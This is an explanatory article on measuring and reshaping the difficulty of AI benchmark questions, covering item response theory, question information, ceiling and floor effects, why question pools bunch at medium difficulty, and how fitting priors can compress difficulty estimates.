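# Difficulty calibration of benchmark questions: why question pools bunch at medium difficulty and how to reshape them

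## What question difficulty is and why its spread matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Usually each task has an answer that can be checked, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks it answers correctly. Educational testers call each scored task an item. AI researchers mostly call it a question, whether it is a multiple-choice problem or a bug to fix. The question pool is the set of questions used to compute a score.

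A benchmark score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions as well as on the model. Difficulty calibration means measuring how hard each question is and then adjusting the pool until it has the mix of difficulties its designers want.

### Proportion correct

Difficulty is estimated from a table that a textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab calls the response matrix. Each row is a model, each column is a question, and each cell records how that model did on that question. A cell can hold right or wrong, a fraction such as the share of repeated attempts that succeeded, or nothing if nobody ran the model on the question. In the invented example below, five models try six questions once each, and 1 marks a correct answer.

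| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Proportion correct | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | |

The bottom row shows the oldest measure of difficulty, the proportion of test-takers who answer a question correctly, so low values mark hard questions. This measure is easy to compute and explain, but it depends on who takes the test. If two newcomers, F and G, replace A and B and answer exactly as E does, Q5 rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and Q4 from 0.4 to 0.8, even though the questions are the same.

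A model's total score also depends on which questions are in the test. Model E scores 83% on the six questions, 100% if the designers remove Q6, and 67% on the last three alone. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, say the main limitation of the older, classical approach is that question statistics depend on who took the test and scores depend on which questions it included. They add that the approach still produced thousands of excellent tests, because testers took care to try their questions on people similar to those who would take the final test. Benchmark designers find this hard to do because next year's models will be stronger than the ones available for the trial.

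### One scale for models and questions

Item response theory (IRT) separates the two influences by giving every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, both as positions on the same scale. Hambleton and Jones trace it to Frederic Lord's doctoral thesis, which appeared as a monograph in 1952, to Allan Birnbaum's technical reports of 1957 and 1958, and to a 1960 book by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model (1PL, often called the Rasch model), is a single formula:

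P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, and it is one half when the two are equal. The unit of the scale is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so a model two logits above a question has odds of about 7.4 to 1, or an 88% chance. Plotted against ability, the chance of success forms an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steepest where ability equals difficulty. A harder question has the same curve shifted to the right, so no two curves cross.

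Models with abilities near 0 will answer a question of difficulty 1 correctly about 27% of the time, and models with abilities near 2 about 73% of the time. The proportion correct nearly triples, although the question's difficulty is the same for both groups. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so software estimates them together by finding the values that make the observed response matrix most probable. F and G do well on nearly everything, which raises their estimated abilities, so their success on Q5 counts less as evidence that Q5 is easy.

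Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, shows the same thing from the test-taker's side with an imaginary boy, Joey, whose ability is exactly 0. Joey takes batches of 100 simulated tests of 20 questions each. He gets about 10 questions right per test when their average difficulty is 0, about 5 when it is 1.5, and about 15 when it is −1.5. His average estimated ability stays close to zero throughout.

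The difficulty scale has no natural zero. Partchev notes that adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so difficulties from two separate analyses are comparable only once the scales are aligned. Hambleton and Jones stress that difficulty is independent of the particular group only where the formula fits the data. AI evaluation also offers little data for estimating difficulty. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a benchmark may have few models relative to its questions, whereas the precision of a difficulty estimate depends mainly on how many test-takers have tried the question.

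*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rejects the average failure rate as a measure of difficulty because difficulty should also reflect how capable the failing models are. This argument is right when different models have tried different questions. But when every model has answered every question, it overstates the case for the one-parameter (1PL) item response theory (IRT) model that the paper goes on to use. *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models* (Harris, 1989) explains that under the 1PL model, the number of correct answers to a question contains everything the data can reveal about its difficulty. Two questions with equal counts therefore get equal difficulties, regardless of which models solved them.

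In *RIDE* (2025), two mathematics questions each had 37.14% correct answers but IRT difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778, because four strong models solved one and missed the other. A 1PL model fitted to complete data would have given both questions the same difficulty, so separating them takes a model that lets questions differ in something besides difficulty.

### Discrimination and guessing

The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination parameter, *a*, which sets how steep the curve is:

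P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but one is steep (*a* = 2) and the other is flat (*a* = 0.5). A model of ability −1 has a 12% chance of answering the steep question correctly and a 38% chance on the flat one. For a model of ability +1, the chances are 88% and 62%, so the steep question separates the two models far better. The curves also cross, which makes the steep question harder for weak models and easier for strong ones. Under the 2PL model, there may therefore be no single answer to which question is harder, and Partchev remarks that some testing specialists dislike the 2PL model for this reason.

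The three-parameter model (3PL) allows for lucky guesses. It adds a floor, *c*, below which the chance of success does not fall:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

On a multiple-choice question with four options, *c* is typically about 0.25. The curve then levels off at 25% for low-ability models instead of falling to zero, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Harris and other older texts include an extra constant of 1.7 in the exponent, so their discrimination values cannot be used directly in the formulas above.

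Models with more parameters fit the data more closely but need more data to estimate. Harris observes that few if any tests meet the 1PL model's assumption that all questions have equal discrimination, but that the model has proved useful anyway. Sun and colleagues used it for 25 AI benchmarks, adding a guessing parameter for the multiple-choice ones.

### How much a question reveals

A question that a model is certain to get right reveals nothing about the model's ability. IRT quantifies how much a question reduces uncertainty about ability at a given level, and calls this quantity information. Information is higher when a small change in ability greatly shifts the chance of a correct answer, and lower when the outcome is noisy. If P is the chance of a correct answer, information equals the squared slope of the curve of P against ability, divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong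 answer. In the 1PL model, the slope and the variance both equal P(1 − P), so information does too.

| Model's ability minus question's difficulty (logits) | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

A question provides the most information, 0.25, when its difficulty equals the model's ability. A question two logits too easy provides less than half of that maximum, and one four logits too easy provides about a fourteenth. Information falls at the same rate for questions that are too hard.

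Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred questions matched to the ability being measured give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2 logits. A hundred questions that are all four logits too easy give a total of 1.8 and a standard error of 0.75 logits. It would take about 1,400 questions that easy to match the precision of the first hundred.

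The amount of information a question gives also depends on discrimination and guessing. In the 2PL model, information is a² × P(1 − P), so when the model's ability matches the question's difficulty, the steep question from the earlier example gives 1.0 and the flat one 0.06. Three logits away, the steep question gives 0.01 and the flat one 0.04, because a steep question is informative only over a narrow range. Guessing reduces information at every ability level, since some correct answers are luck. With *a* = 1 and a 25% floor, a question at the model's level gives 0.15 instead of 0.25.

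The spread of a pool matters because the same number of questions can measure one ability level precisely or a wide range adequately, and the designer has to choose. If 60 questions all have difficulty 0, the standard error is 0.26 logits for a model of ability 0 and 0.97 for a model of ability 4. If the pool instead has 12 questions at each of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the standard error rises to 0.41 at ability 0 and falls to 0.47 at ability 4.

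### Ceilings and floors

When models become too strong for a question pool, they fall on the flat right-hand end of every question's curve. Two models at four and five logits above every question would score 98.2% and 99.3%, so a full logit of ability changes the score by only about one question in a hundred. If the questions were harder, so that one model was half a logit below them and the other half a logit above, the scores would be 38% and 62%. Testers call the compression at the top a ceiling effect and the matching compression near zero a floor effect. AI researchers call a benchmark saturated when it is at its ceiling and can no longer separate the top models.

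*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both score near the top on WinoGrande, an older commonsense test. Ho and colleagues apply the S-curve to whole benchmarks, treating each as one large question with its own difficulty and slope. On their fitted scale, WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1, o1 at its high setting has capability 2.28, and o3 has 2.51, so their predicted scores are about 91% and 92%. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, reached this state more recently. R&D World reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 94.1% and that Anthropic considered the benchmark saturated and planned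 to stop reporting it.

Individual questions can be too easy or too hard to separate models even when the benchmark as a whole is not. *BrainBench* (March 2026) tested eight models on 100 commonsense questions designed to be trivially easy for people. It reports that all eight models answered the same 10 questions correctly in every run, and that no model ever answered another three correctly. Those 13 questions did not separate the eight models, though they might separate weaker or stronger ones. The three that every model failed also show that a question's difficulty for models can differ greatly from its difficulty for people.

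IRT does not handle such questions well either. Q1 and Q6 in the small matrix above have no finite difficulty. Lowering Q1's difficulty, for example, always fits its five successes out of five slightly better, no matter how low it already is. Harris notes that LOGIST, a standard estimation program of the time, gave no estimate for questions that everyone or no one answered correctly, or for test-takers with perfect or zero scores.

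### A score is an average over a difficulty profile

A pool's difficulty profile is the distribution of its questions over difficulty. Sun and colleagues describe a benchmark score as a model's expected success at each level of difficulty, averaged over the questions in the pool. Each level therefore counts in proportion to its number of questions, and a level with no questions doesn't affect the score.

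Suppose model X has ability 3, model Y has ability 4, and questions are either easy (difficulty −1) or hard (difficulty 3.5). X answers an easy question correctly 98.2% of the time and Y 99.3%. On a hard question, X is correct 37.8% of the time and Y 62.2%. The models' expected scores on two pools of 100 questions are shown below.

| Pool | Model X | Model Y | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 easy, 5 hard | 95.2% | 97.5% | 2.3 |
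| 5 easy, 95 hard | 40.8% | 64.1% | 23.3 |

With one attempt per question, chance alone gives the gap on the easy-heavy pool a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a careful reader would call the models tied. On the hard-heavy pool, the gap between the same models is about three and a half times its standard error.

In all three IRT formulas, the stronger model has the better chance on every question as long as discrimination is positive. Changing the difficulty profile can therefore widen or narrow the expected gap between two models but cannot reverse it. Sun and colleagues also warn of reversals, which require one model to be ahead at some difficulty levels and behind at others. *JE-IRT* (2025) argues that language models have no single ranking, partly because weaker models answer some questions that stronger ones miss. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because luck produces the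 same pattern. On a hard question from the example, X succeeds and Y fails about 14% of the time.

The leftover errors in Ho and colleagues' fit are better evidence that a single scale of difficulty is an approximation. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text. The approximation is safest when all the questions in a pool draw on much the same skill.

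## Why question pools bunch at medium difficulty

MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, covers 57 academic subjects. *Better Datasets Start From RefineLab* (Luo, Huang et al., 2025) reports that medium questions dominate its College Chemistry part, which makes that part a poor fit for a stress test of 40% medium and 60% hard questions. Not every pool is mostly medium, and published difficulty profiles differ partly because they come from different judges and describe difficulty for different test-takers.

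### Difficulty profiles of real pools

The College Chemistry difficulty labels are based on a language model's judgments, not on anyone's answers to the questions. The model (GPT-4o by default) compares each question with reference questions that already have difficulty ratings, considering factors such as the number of reasoning steps and the background knowledge required. The Elo formula, best known from chess, uses the results to update the question's rating, and cut-offs divide the ratings into easy, medium and hard. The share of questions labelled medium therefore depends on where the cut-offs are set as well as on the questions themselves.

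GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, also looks mostly medium by the same method. Luo and colleagues compared the difficulty distribution of 1,000 of its questions with three target profiles, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was 0.115 from the stress-test profile, 0.120 from an even split, and 0.143 from a profile of 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard. These distances are consistent with a pool that is roughly two-thirds medium and a quarter hard, with very few easy questions.

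For models, however, GSM8K is easy. *RankLLM* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimated difficulty from the answers of 30 models to 35,550 questions in six benchmarks. A question's difficulty score rises when models fail it, and rises more when those models are competent. A model's competency score rises when it solves difficult questions, and the calculation repeats until both sets of scores settle. GSM8K came out skewed towards easy questions. The results in Luo and colleagues also suggest that GSM8K is easy for models. Of the seven models they ran on the original GSM8K, the top five scored within 2.2 points of each other, as models near a ceiling tend to do.

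None of the six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues examined had a single peak at medium difficulty. HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, also skewed easy. MATH, a set of competition problems, skewed toward hard questions. MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU meant to be harder, had two peaks, and the science benchmark GPQA had a fairly even spread of difficulty.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives actual counts for MMLU, based on 66 models from before November 2023, and for MMLU-Pro, based on 72 models from after June 2024. In this table, discrimination is the correlation across models between the score on a question and the total score on all the others.

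| Proportion correct | MMLU questions | Mean discrimination | MMLU-Pro questions | Mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 and above | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The MMLU counts cover 567 of its roughly 14,000 questions. About 61% of them lie between 0.2 and 0.6, and the easy end is almost empty. The MMLU-Pro counts cover 1,000 questions, minus 22 on which every model scored the same, and about two-thirds of them lie above 0.6. MMLU-Pro was tested on newer models, so these higher values don't mean it is the easier benchmark.

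MMLU itself looks easy with different test-takers. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted an IRT model to the answers of 12 models, eight of them strong for their time, on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. MMLU had the ninth-highest average difficulty, above only HellaSwag and the science test ARC-C. Across all 11 benchmarks, question difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3.0. Because the study used so few models, part of the narrow range of difficulties may come from the fitting rather than the questions.

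The mix of test-takers can also make questions bunch at medium difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues used only their large models, with more than 50 billion parameters, 58% of the questions were rated overly easy. With only small or only medium-sized models, more than 30% were rated impossible. With all sizes together, less than 3% of questions fell at the extremes. A question that every large model solves and every small one fails gets a middling share of correct answers in the mixed group, although it is not of medium difficulty for any model in it.

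Some question pools bunch at medium difficulty for some test-takers, while several widely used ones bunch at the easy end. Bunching at medium difficulty has several possible causes, some better supported by evidence than others.

### Selection rules from classical testing

Developers of classical tests try out more questions than they need and discard those whose answers hardly vary within the trial group. If a proportion p of the group answers correctly, the variance of the right-or-wrong scores is p(1 − p), which, like information in the 1PL model, is highest when p is one half. Questions of medium difficulty also separate the most pairs of test-takers, meaning pairs in which one person answers correctly and the other doesn't. In a group of 100, a question that 50 people answer correctly separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, while one that 90 answer correctly separates 90 × 10 = 900.

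Developers also discard questions that correlate weakly with the rest of the test, which favours medium difficulty. Suppose total scores follow a bell curve, and everyone above a certain total gets a question right while everyone below it gets it wrong. The correlation between the question and the total is 0.80 if half the group answers correctly but 0.58 if only a tenth does, even though the question separates high and low scorers perfectly in both cases. A fixed minimum correlation is therefore harder to reach for very easy and very hard questions.

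Frederic Lord worked out much of the theory behind these habits. In *The Relation of the Reliability of Multiple-Choice Tests* (1952), he derived a formula for how closely test scores track ability, given the difficulties of the questions and the correlations between them. Under his assumptions, this measure equals the square root of the test's reliability (the consistency of its scores), so a developer who chose difficulties to raise reliability also improved the measurement of ability.

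Lord (1952), in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, described the trade-off illustrated by the earlier 60-question example. If questions discriminate equally well, a set suited to one ability level separates people near that level better than a set of mixed difficulty does. A developer who cares most about the typical test-taker therefore has reason to favor questions suited to the middle of the group.

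The best proportion correct can be higher than one half. Lord (1951), in *An Investigation of the Relation of the Reliability of Multiple Choice Tests*, examined multiple-choice tests separately because people can guess the right answer. Under the three-parameter IRT model with a guessing floor of 25%, a question is most informative about test-takers who get it right 68% of the time. For both benchmarks in the table above, discrimination is also highest at proportions correct between 0.6 and 0.8.

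Zhou and colleagues selected AI benchmark questions for discrimination by keeping the 400 with the steepest estimated curves. When weak models were included, the variance of model scores was 0.184 on this subset and 0.043 on the full pool. Among the strong models alone, the subset's variance was zero to four decimal places. Selection had favoured questions that separated strong models from weak ones but could not separate the strong models from each other.

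The preference for medium-difficulty questions is well established in theory, and the experiment demonstrates a related effect on AI questions. It is only plausible that the makers of MMLU or similar benchmarks applied such a rule. Some benchmarks reuse human exams, so their makers may have inherited the rule from the exam writers. RACE, a reading benchmark, takes its questions from English exams for Chinese middle and high school students, and the exam writers may already have selected questions suited to the middle of the student range. Those questions may not be of medium difficulty for language models.

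### Filters that remove the extremes

Analysts often drop questions that every model solves or every model fails. Zhang and colleagues did this before estimating difficulty, but such questions made up only 2% of the total. Removing so few questions from the extremes does not cause the rest to bunch at medium difficulty.

The filter removes more questions when the trial group is small. If each of three models independently has a 90% chance of solving a question, all three will solve it 73% of the time, and the filter will drop it. With 30 such models, that chance falls to 4%. A benchmark maker who screens a draft with a few similar models could therefore lose many of the easy questions and, by the same arithmetic, many of the hard ones. It is unclear how often this has happened.

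Some filters cut only one end. Adversarial filtering drops questions that current models already solve, so it produces hard pools instead of medium ones.

Checks for faulty questions are more likely to remove hard questions. A question with a wrong answer key looks much like a very hard question in the response matrix, because even strong models rarely give the listed answer. In the MMLU sample, a quarter of the questions had a proportion correct below 0.2, although blind guessing among four options would give 0.25. Their average discrimination was about zero, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* treats as a warning sign of a problematic question. Some of these questions probably have wrong keys or misleading wording, while others may be sound but too hard for the models of 2023. A maintainer who deleted every low-discrimination question would lose both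 kinds.

The same confusion affects a more elaborate check. The IRT model in Zhou and colleagues has a fourth parameter, feasibility, which is the highest success rate that even a very able model can reach on a question. They interpret low feasibility as a sign of vague or flawed questions. But their ranking of the 11 benchmarks by feasibility is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by difficulty. TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems that apply theorems, is the hardest and least feasible, and ARC-C is the easiest and most feasible. Hard subjects may attract more flawed questions, but it is also hard to tell, from only 12 models, whether a question is unanswerable or just too hard for all of them.

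Deleting low-feasibility questions would therefore tend to remove hard ones and shift the pool towards medium or easy difficulty. This effect is plausible but has not been demonstrated. Measuring it would require difficulty profiles of the same benchmark before and after cleaning.

### Question writers and raters

Writers may avoid very easy questions because they look trivial, and very hard ones because they take a long time to write and check. This explanation is also only plausible, since most research on test writers is about whether experts can predict difficulty at all, not why they avoid certain questions.

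Studies conflict on whether experts can predict how difficult a question will be. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar had experts predict the difficulty and discrimination of questions on the Test of Standard Written English. Even after extended training, their predictions fell far short of high accuracy, and they could not pinpoint what made a question hard. *An Analysis of Test Writers' Expertise* (Enright and Bejar, 1989) found that expert test writers predicted the difficulty of analogy questions quite well. Accuracy may depend on the type of question, perhaps because an analogy has few parts to judge.

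When writers predict difficulty poorly, they have trouble producing very easy or very hard questions on purpose. If intended and actual difficulty have a correlation of 0.5, questions aimed two standard deviations above the average will typically land only one above it. A writer who wants a block of very hard questions will get many that are only somewhat hard. Random prediction errors don't by themselves make a pool bunch at medium difficulty, because they go in both directions.

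Raters who avoid extreme labels would instead make a pool look bunched at medium difficulty when it is not. GSM8K could be an example, since a language model rated most of its questions as medium, but they were easy for the models tested on them. Another possible explanation is that the rater counted reasoning steps, which measures how much work a question involves, and a model may do that work reliably.

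### Subsets chosen to predict the full score

Running a model on thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers look for small subsets that can be used to predict the score on the full benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) selects questions with a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which uses the results of a group of source models on every question. It first selects the question whose results are most informative about the source models' full scores. It then adds questions one at a time, favoring those that are informative about the full scores but overlap little with the questions already chosen.

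This procedure favours medium questions because results that hardly vary provide little information about anything else. The most information a question's results can provide is their entropy, which measures how unpredictable they are. Entropy is 1 bit if half the source models solve the question, 0.47 bits if nine-tenths do, and 0.21 bits if only one in 30 does. Bowyer and colleagues plotted the share of models that failed each question and found that mRMR subsets of MMLU-Pro and other benchmarks concentrate on medium difficulty. Subsets from two competing methods, which group similar questions and take a representative from each group, stayed closer to the full pool's difficulty profile.

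The mRMR subsets predict scores well for models similar to the source models. With 30 source models and a tenth of the questions, the typical error in the predicted score was 1.9 points, averaged over seven benchmarks, compared with 3.5 points when using the average score on a random tenth. When the source models came from the weaker half and the test models from the top 30%, the error for mRMR rose to 11.4 points, while the random sample's was 3.8.

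Crowding in the middle probably accounts for only part of that failure. Subsets found by random search and used with the same kind of regression had an error almost as large, 11.2 points. Most of the error therefore seems to come from applying a formula fitted on weak models to strong ones. Bowyer and colleagues still advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models, since such models may pass or fail every question.

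This is the most directly demonstrated of the proposed causes, but it explains bunching only in shortened versions of benchmarks, because the full pool keeps its original difficulty distribution.

### Why medium difficulty is temporary

A question is of medium difficulty only relative to the models being tested. If a benchmark's makers centre its difficulty on what models can do at release, the same questions become easy as models improve.

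Suppose a pool has 20 questions at difficulty −1, 60 at 0 and 20 at 1, and its designers call a question medium if models succeed on it between 30% and 70% of the time. Models of ability 0 succeed 73%, 50% and 27% of the time on the three groups, so 60 of the 100 questions are medium. Models of ability 2 succeed 95%, 88% and 73% of the time, so none of the questions are medium for them, and the expected score rises from 50% to 87%.

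MMLU seems to have followed this path. Only 2 of the 567 sampled questions had a proportion correct of 0.8 or more among models from before November 2023. For the somewhat newer and mostly strong models in Zhou and colleagues, MMLU was already one of the easiest of the 11 benchmarks. The comparison is indirect because the two analyses used different question sets and difficulty measures. MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder, with more answer options and expert review, yet 37% of its sampled questions had a proportion correct of 0.8 or more among models from after June 2024.

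Spreading questions more evenly across difficulty levels delays the problem, because some questions remain hard for longer. GPQA had the most even profile of the six benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' study, which included models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But by June 2026, models were scoring near the ceiling on its Diamond subset.

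## Measuring difficulty from models' answers

Difficulty depends on who is taking the test, so the evaluator first chooses which models to use. The evaluator then collects several answers from each model to each question, checks the response matrix, fits an IRT model, and checks the fit. Sun and colleagues followed these steps for 25 benchmarks in October 2026 and published the resulting difficulties. Their results suggest that a dozen models are enough to rank most questions in a stable order. The method is much weaker for the easiest and hardest questions, which every model passes or every model fails.

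### Choosing models and collecting answers

Sun and colleagues used 12 models for the 21 benchmarks that do not involve agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). To choose them, they divided the range of overall scores on Text Arena, a public leaderboard, into 10 equal tiers and drew one model at random from each. They then added one model from the top of the leaderboard and one from the bottom. The 12 models range from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. For the four agent benchmarks, they used published results for 15 to 66 proprietary models.

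The models need to span a wide range of ability because a model's answers give little information about the difficulty of questions far above or below its level. Under the 1PL model, an answer's information about difficulty is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer, the same as its information about ability. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another version of the RankLLM paper, reports a test in which 20 people judged which of two questions was harder, for 70 pairs. Difficulties estimated from all 30 models matched the majority view on 90% of the pairs, compared with only 39% to 64% for difficulties estimated from models of similar size. Human judgment is an imperfect standard for what models find hard, but the difference is large.

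Models usually answer with some randomness, so a single attempt is a noisy measure of a model's chance of success. Sun and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question on four small sets, of 30 or 40 questions each, from the AMC and AIME mathematics competitions. They sampled 8 per question on the other mathematics benchmarks and 4 on the rest, but the agent results had one attempt per task.

The table below shows how repeated attempts affect the standard error of a question's estimated difficulty, in logits. The values are for an idealised case with 12 models whose abilities are known and evenly spaced from −2.75 to 2.75.

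| True difficulty | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (middle of the models) | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 2.75 (level with the strongest) | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5.25 (2.5 above the strongest) | 2.30 | 1.15 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Repeated attempts measure more precisely how these 12 models do on a question, but they don't add test-takers, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out. In its simulations, the error in question parameters fell with the square root of the number of distinct models. Suppose accidents of training make any given question about one logit easier or harder for each model than its overall ability predicts. With 12 models, these differences alone would shift the estimate for a medium-difficulty question by about 0.3 logits, however many attempts each model made. The 0.13 in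 the table is therefore too low if the difficulties are meant to hold for other models.

Models from the same family probably share some quirks, so 12 related models give less information about a question's difficulty than 12 unrelated ones. With 192 unrelated models, the same quirks would shift the difficulty estimate by only about 0.08 logits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used 192 models to calibrate more than 5,000 safety questions, though many of those models may be related.

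### Checking the response matrix

Sun and colleagues ran four checks on each matrix before fitting. Two of these checks were for ceiling and floor effects. They computed 4p(1 − p) for each model, where p is the model's overall success rate, and averaged the results over models. This quantity is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. They did the same for questions. Both averages had to be at least 0.3, the value for a success rate of about 8% or 92%.

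The remaining checks test whether models and questions keep a consistent order, as the 1PL model implies. The researchers ranked the models by overall success rate and counted how often a stronger model did worse than a weaker one on the same question. They also counted how often a model did worse on an easier question than on a harder one. They required both inversion rates to be 0.3 or lower. Random answers would give a rate of about 0.5, excluding ties.

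All 25 benchmarks passed, some narrowly. Stronger models did worse than weaker ones in only 4% of comparisons on the 2024 AIME, but in 26% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. MedQA is multiple-choice, and lucky guesses produce such inversions. On a logic test that asks models to put five objects in order, the inversion rate for questions was 29%, just within the limit.

Because these checks are averages, a benchmark can pass them even if every model solves, or fails, many of its questions. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) deleted such questions before fitting, along with duplicates and questions that fewer than 30 models had attempted. Deleting questions that every model solves or fails does little harm to a comparison of the models in the sample, but it removes the easiest and hardest questions from the pool's difficulty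 profile. An evaluator who wants to describe that profile should at least report how many questions they deleted from each end.

### The likelihood and the scale

Fitting maximises the probability of the observed answers. If a model succeeds on c of K attempts and has a chance P of success on each, the logarithm of the probability of that result is, apart from a constant:

c × log(P) + (K − c) × log(1 − P)

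The log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the observed answers over all models and questions. Under the 1PL model, a question's best-fitting difficulty is the one at which the expected number of models that answer it correctly equals the observed number. Likewise, a model's best-fitting ability is the one at which its expected number of correct answers equals the observed number. Software adjusts the difficulties and abilities until both conditions hold.

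These conditions don't fix the zero point of the scale. The 2PL model doesn't fix the unit either, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* therefore imposes two constraints. In its analysis of MMLU, for example, it sets the mean ability of a reference group of models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

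Sun and colleagues fixed the scale with priors, which are assumptions about plausible values made before seeing the answers. They gave every ability and difficulty a standard normal prior, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their fit is Bayesian, meaning it combines the priors with the likelihood into a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is given both.

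Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the likelihood, so only these priors determine where zero falls on the scale. They favour the position at which all the abilities and difficulties together average zero. With 12 models and 500 questions, the questions dominate that average, so the mean difficulty is close to zero whether the benchmark contains school arithmetic or olympiad problems. Because the study fitted each benchmark separately, a difficulty of 1 does not mean the same thing on different benchmarks.

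The bell curve is also an assumption about the models' abilities, which Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) question in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Statisticians developed IRT software for human tests, and the abilities of AI models may be skewed or clustered. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (Lee, 2026) refitted 504 data sets from 273 studies with a flexible distribution in place of the bell curve. Score reliability usually changed little when the question estimates stayed fixed, but refitting those estimates too produced larger changes in some data sets.

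### How fitting can bunch the estimates

The likelihood alone gives no finite difficulty to a question that every model fails. A prior produces a finite value by making very large difficulties implausible. With a standard normal prior, the most probable difficulty is the one at which expected successes exceed observed successes by exactly the difficulty itself. If 12 models of ability 0 each fail once, the condition is

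12 / (1 + exp(difficulty)) = difficulty

and the solution is about 1.76. The result is the same whether the question's true difficulty is 4 or 40. Ten times as many failures raise it only to about 3.5.

The prior also pulls difficulty estimates toward its center for questions that a few models solve. The next table shows the most probable difficulty at several success rates when all the models have ability 0.

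| Share of attempts that succeed | No prior | Standard normal prior, 12 attempts in all | Standard normal prior, 120 attempts in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| 1/12 | 2.40 | 1.39 | 2.18 |
| 0 | no finite value | 1.76 | 3.50 |

A pool can therefore look bunched when it is not. Suppose a pool's true difficulties run evenly from −6 to 6 logits and 12 models of ability 0 answer each question once. Every estimate falls between −1.76 and 1.76, so a pool that spans 12 logits seems to span about 3.5. Many questions also get estimates exactly at one of those two limits. The distortion is smaller in real studies because their models differ in ability, and a failure by a strong model raises the difficulty estimate more than a failure by an average one.

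The number of attempts also affects the estimated difficulty of the hardest questions. If 12 models of ability 0 never solve a question, its most probable difficulty is about 2.8 after 4 attempts each, 3.3 after 8 and 4.4 after 32. Sun and colleagues used 4, 8 or 32 attempts depending on the benchmark, so the number of attempts alone could explain part of any difference in difficulty spread between an AIME set and a coding benchmark.

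The width of the prior is also a choice. With a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the same 12 failures give a difficulty of 3.4 instead of 1.76. Sun and colleagues tried priors with a centre and width estimated partly from the data, and found the resulting difficulties highly consistent with the original ones. This is reassuring for most of the questions, but the distance between the extreme questions and the rest could change even if the order stayed the same and the correlation was high.

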